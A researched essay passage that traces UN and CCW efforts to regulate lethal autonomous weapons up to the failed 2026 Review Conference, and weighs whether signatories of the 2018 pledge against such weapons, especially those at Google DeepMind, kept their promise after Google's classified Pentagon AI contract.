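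Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the 2023 resolution in the full Assembly, while China, Israel and North Korea abstained, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Arab News Japan's *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) reported that the United States voted in favour. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, which a state could support even if it opposed a treaty.

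In 2024 the Assembly went further and set up a forum for discussing the weapons, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states were among those abstaining. Poland and the Baltic states would soon leave the land mine treaty, and fear of Russia is a likely reason for both the abstentions and the withdrawals.

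The following year's resolution called on the CCW talks in Geneva to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full UN General Assembly passed the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December. In October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

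In these resolutions, governments expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and weapons reaching armed groups. AI researchers had raised all three concerns in 2015, and the pledge repeated the first. Researchers may well have helped make these concerns familiar to diplomats. If so, the influence came from a decade of letters, briefings and campaigning, and the pledge's effect cannot reliably be separated from the rest.

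### The 2026 Review Conference

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked states to agree on binding rules by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

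On 5 September the expert group, under a Dutch chair, reached consensus among 128 states on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). States had argued about a definition since 2014. The agreement weakens the old objection that nobody can define these weapons, though the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to water down the text.

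The decision on a treaty fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding treaty and wanted to finish them within a year. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This count is not directly comparable with the 30 states on the pledge page, because a binding instrument might regulate some autonomous weapons instead of banning them all, and the 98 include states that were only open to negotiations.

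The proposal failed just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, attributes the failure to Russia. Jurist attributes it to both Russia and the United States. Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing humanitarian law was enough, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

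Instead, the conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the group has drafted it. The group still works by consensus, so the countries that blocked the treaty in November can block it again in two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear negotiating mandate.

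Max Tegmark, one of the critics, complained that states had found it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Neither ABC News nor Jurist mentioned the pledge in its report.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for land mines. In 1996 the CCW's consensus rule had also prevented a ban on mines, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate one elsewhere, and they finished within about a year. Doing the same for autonomous weapons would probably produce stricter rules, but without the signatures of Russia and the United States.

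## Have the signatories kept their promise?

The pledge faced its hardest test in April 2026, when Google agreed to supply the US Department of Defense with AI for classified work, including Gemini. Google DeepMind builds Gemini as a family of general-purpose models, not as a weapon. DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, had all signed the pledge. Whether the signatories who stayed at Google kept their promise depends mostly on whether building Gemini now counts as "support" for lethal autonomous weapons.

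### DeepMind's earlier commitments

DeepMind's founders had limited military use of their work before the pledge existed. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes", in Demis Hassabis's words. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 9 June 2026, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

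This condition was much broader than the pledge, since it covered logistics and intelligence work as well as weapons. Supplying models for classified military work is hard to reconcile with the condition, even if the pledge allows it. But the condition was a term of a private sale, and outsiders cannot tell whether the parties later changed it.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from the AI principles it had adopted after the Project Maven protests. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Sundar Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. A columnist in Business Standard found it troubling that Hassabis "of all people" had co-written it, because he had signed the pledge.

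In a later interview Hassabis denied that he had compromised. He said Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the basic rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner answered in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

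Turner is right that something changed, since Google deleted its list of uses it would refuse. The deletion did not break the pledge by itself, because a company can drop a ban on all weapons and still refuse to work on autonomous ones. But it removed a published rule that staff could have cited against the contract that followed.

### The dispute over Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "all lawful use" terms, which let a government use an AI system for any purpose it considers lawful. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo that month also apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "lawful" therefore gave suppliers very little assurance that their models would be kept out of autonomous weapons.

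Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a Pentagon contract that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday 27 February to remove those limits. According to AIDIRECTORY's *Google DeepMind scientist backs Anthropic limits in Pentagon dispute* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, he threatened to cancel the contract, label the company a "supply chain risk", and possibly invoke a law that can force companies to put government needs first. Anthropic refused. Hegseth ordered the label that Friday, and the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI. Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

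Dean took Anthropic's side on 25 February. He wrote on X that his position had not changed since he signed the pledge in 2018, and that a machine should not decide to take a human life. Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic* noted that he posted within hours of the ultimatum and shared the pledge's text again.

Google's staff tried to use this. More than 100 of its AI employees wrote to Dean asking for the same limits as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Separately, 175 Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI published an open letter, "We will not be divided", urging their leaders to jointly refuse the Pentagon's demands. In March Dean, whom Turner had helped to recruit, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. By Turner's count, 18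 people from Google DeepMind also signed.

Max Tegmark, who announced the pledge in Stockholm, also praised the resistance. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he argued that safety should not depend on "a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to turn the limits into law.

### Google's contract

Google signed a deal on 27 April allowing the Pentagon to use its AI in classified work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract. In a letter that mentioned lethal autonomous weapons, more than 600 employees had just urged Pichai to refuse classified work, as Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) reported. A DeepMind researcher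 quoted in the newsletter Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* said senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in. Staff learned of the deal from news stories shared in group chats.

Most public knowledge of the contract's wording comes from the news site The Information. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) adds that classified networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The parties agree that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and Google must adjust its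 safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Reporters summarised these terms in opposite ways. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* described them as apparently including limits on autonomous weapons, while The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described them as lacking Anthropic's restrictions. The second description is closer to the practical effect. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on X that "should not" imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, and that Google appears to have agreed to remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful purpose. He added that autonomous targeting can sometimes be lawful.

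Even under an enforceable version, an officer's approval of a mission in a certain area might have counted as "appropriate" oversight, although the weapon would then pick its own victims there. The pledge's signatories rejected delegating that choice to a weapon.

Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security. It said it was providing access to its commercial models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The supplier can ordinarily screen these requests, but Turner guessed that the military would run Gemini on isolated machines that Google cannot see into. Google's announcements make this plausible. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the company said in May 2025 that customers could use Gemini for top-secret work and that the Pentagon had authorised a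 version of Google's cloud hardware that is cut off from outside networks.

### Turner's argument

Turner bases the case against the signatories who stayed at Google DeepMind on the pledge's text, in which they promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They work to make Gemini as capable as possible, and Google supplies it to a military that wants AI in such weapons. As evidence that the military wants this, Turner states that the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons in 2026 than for the Marine Corps. Google has also given up its power to rule out this use. Turner concludes that a signatory who knows all this and keeps building Gemini is supporting the weapons.

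Google agreed to terms under which it would not find out if anyone put Gemini into a weapon. In Turner's words, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", so the argument does not depend on proof that anyone has done so.

Turner sees three honest options for a signatory: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it and why, or quit. Turner does not count keeping one's name on the list and saying nothing as an honest option. Turner also thinks silence does lasting damage, because companies and governments learn that they can ignore such people's next commitment too.

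The conclusion depends on what counts as "support". On a sensible reading, a supplier supports a weapon if its product makes a real difference to the weapon, if it has good reason to expect that use, and if it passes up a realistic chance to prevent it. If "support" covered any help to a company with a military customer, an accountant at Google would break the pledge, and so would the firm that supplies Google's electricity. Few signatories can have meant that. If it covered only people who intend to build an autonomous weapon, the word would add almost nothing to "participate".

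Google gave up that chance, and after the dispute with Anthropic it had good reason to expect that the Pentagon might want AI for autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether Gemini would make a real difference. A large language model is poorly suited to steering a small drone, but it could sift intelligence and decide whom the drone should look for.

There is also no public evidence of such a use. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reported in 2026 that fully autonomous AI weapons were not in use. It also described a March demonstration of Project Maven, which had grown into a system for choosing a target, planning an attack and using force. The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described a close relationship. But the contracts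 show only what the military is permitted to do, and its actual use of the systems is classified. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute has asked for more transparency about these dealings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

### Replies to Turner

Turner anticipated the most obvious reply, that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it. That is often true: a company that sells trucks to an army does not support every order the drivers receive, and the pledge accepts that armed forces will use AI. But the reply is weaker when the seller has particular reason to expect the bad use, and Google signed two months after a rival had risked its business over the same clause.

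Google could have refused without giving up all its military customers. Turner had drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that permitted missile defence and logistics but required human control over each attack on people. Turner sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff, but the staff never gave Turner an assessment. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms and that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied its models anyway. Google could still have refused, and the signatories' promise was about their own conduct, whatever xAI did.

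In February Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records of an internal ethics review, as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* also reported. The withdrawal is the best evidence that Google still refuses some weapons work. However, the reviewers had a specific drone project to judge. The April contract does not require the military to bring each use of Gemini to Google, so there may be no specific project for a similar review to assess.

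Hassabis's case for working with governments is more serious. If democracies fall behind in military AI, the harm may be much greater than the loss of a contract clause. Turner grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that Google could have supplied AI for acceptable uses and refused the others, or lobbied Congress for legal limits. Hassabis's reasoning may also justify giving up the pledge, which is one of Turner's three options, but it does not show that he is keeping it.

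The last defence is that signatories do more good inside Google than outside. Turner questions whether they are steering the company at all, since the contract contains no binding concession to the employees who objected. Staff pressure did have some effect. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated over Google partly because its employees had signed the brief for Anthropic. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

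Nobody outside the negotiations can settle this. Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. That is plausible, but Dean might have threatened to resign and still failed to get stronger terms.

### Russell and Bengio

Turner was also disappointed in two famous signatories outside Google, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. On 25 February all three attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found. On stage Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and defended a company's right not to sell its product for a given purpose. But he said it was up to Google and OpenAI whether to take the same stand. The association's leaders told the audience they would poll members on a public statement, but by Turner's account neither the poll nor the statement followed. The association's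 interim director, Mark Nitzberg, gave Turner several reasons, among them a lack of time and doubts about joining the news cycle. Bengio's office told Turner, without explanation, that no statement would come.

Neither Russell nor Bengio appears to have replied publicly to the essay, so the private exchanges rest on Turner's word, and Turner advises readers to weight them accordingly. Turner's complaint against the two men is about leadership, and neither broke the pledge by keeping quiet. They do not build Gemini, and promising not to support a weapon did not oblige them to denounce everyone who might.

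### Who left Google, and why

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after Turner's longer essay appeared, Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years. He and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Dean said that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*.

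Turner added a note to the essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, while admitting that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. That is generous, because Dean worked at Google for three months after the contract, his stated reasons for leaving were about a start-up, and Google has invested in the new company and supplies its computing power. The charge of continuing support is much weaker, however, now that he no longer builds Gemini for Google.

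Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the same day, but stayed as its chairman and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A spokesperson told Axios that his move and Dean's were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Hassabis has not renounced the pledge and does not seem to have explained publicly how the April contract fits it.

Several less famous employees did resign over the contract. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, announced his departure in June. The headline of Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, comes from his criticism. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed", resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military work was not meaningful or sufficient.

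Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, stopped working the day after the deal became public. She used sick leave and holiday, then left on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she also objected to Google's work for Israel. Like the Maven protesters in 2018, she objected to much more than autonomous weapons. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and principles and that employees have channels for raising concerns.

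In May, DeepMind's British staff had also begun trying to form a union (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). None of this has made Google withdraw, as it did from Maven. One reason may be that protest has become riskier. Google fired more than two dozen employees in 2024 after protests against its Israeli contract.

### Musk, Suleyman and Clearpath

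On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible, presented the deals as a declaration of support for the armed forces "for all lawful use cases".

Musk runs SpaceX, and xAI had already accepted the same terms as Google. He signed the pledge himself, and unlike Dean, he cannot say his employer overruled him. If building Gemini for Google counts as support, choosing to offer xAI's models on these terms counts more clearly.

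Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, is less directly connected to military work. He joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Microsoft sells cloud computing and software to the military, but his teams did not make those products, so the company's agreement alone does not show that he contributed anything. Unlike Google, Microsoft also filed a brief in Anthropic's case.

Clearpath Robotics, which signed as a company, is not among the eight. It can keep the pledge more easily than Google because it makes mobile robots. To arm one, somebody would have to fit a gun and write software to aim it, and Clearpath can refuse to help with either. Google's customer, however, can switch the same model from summarising reports to selecting targets without asking for a new product.
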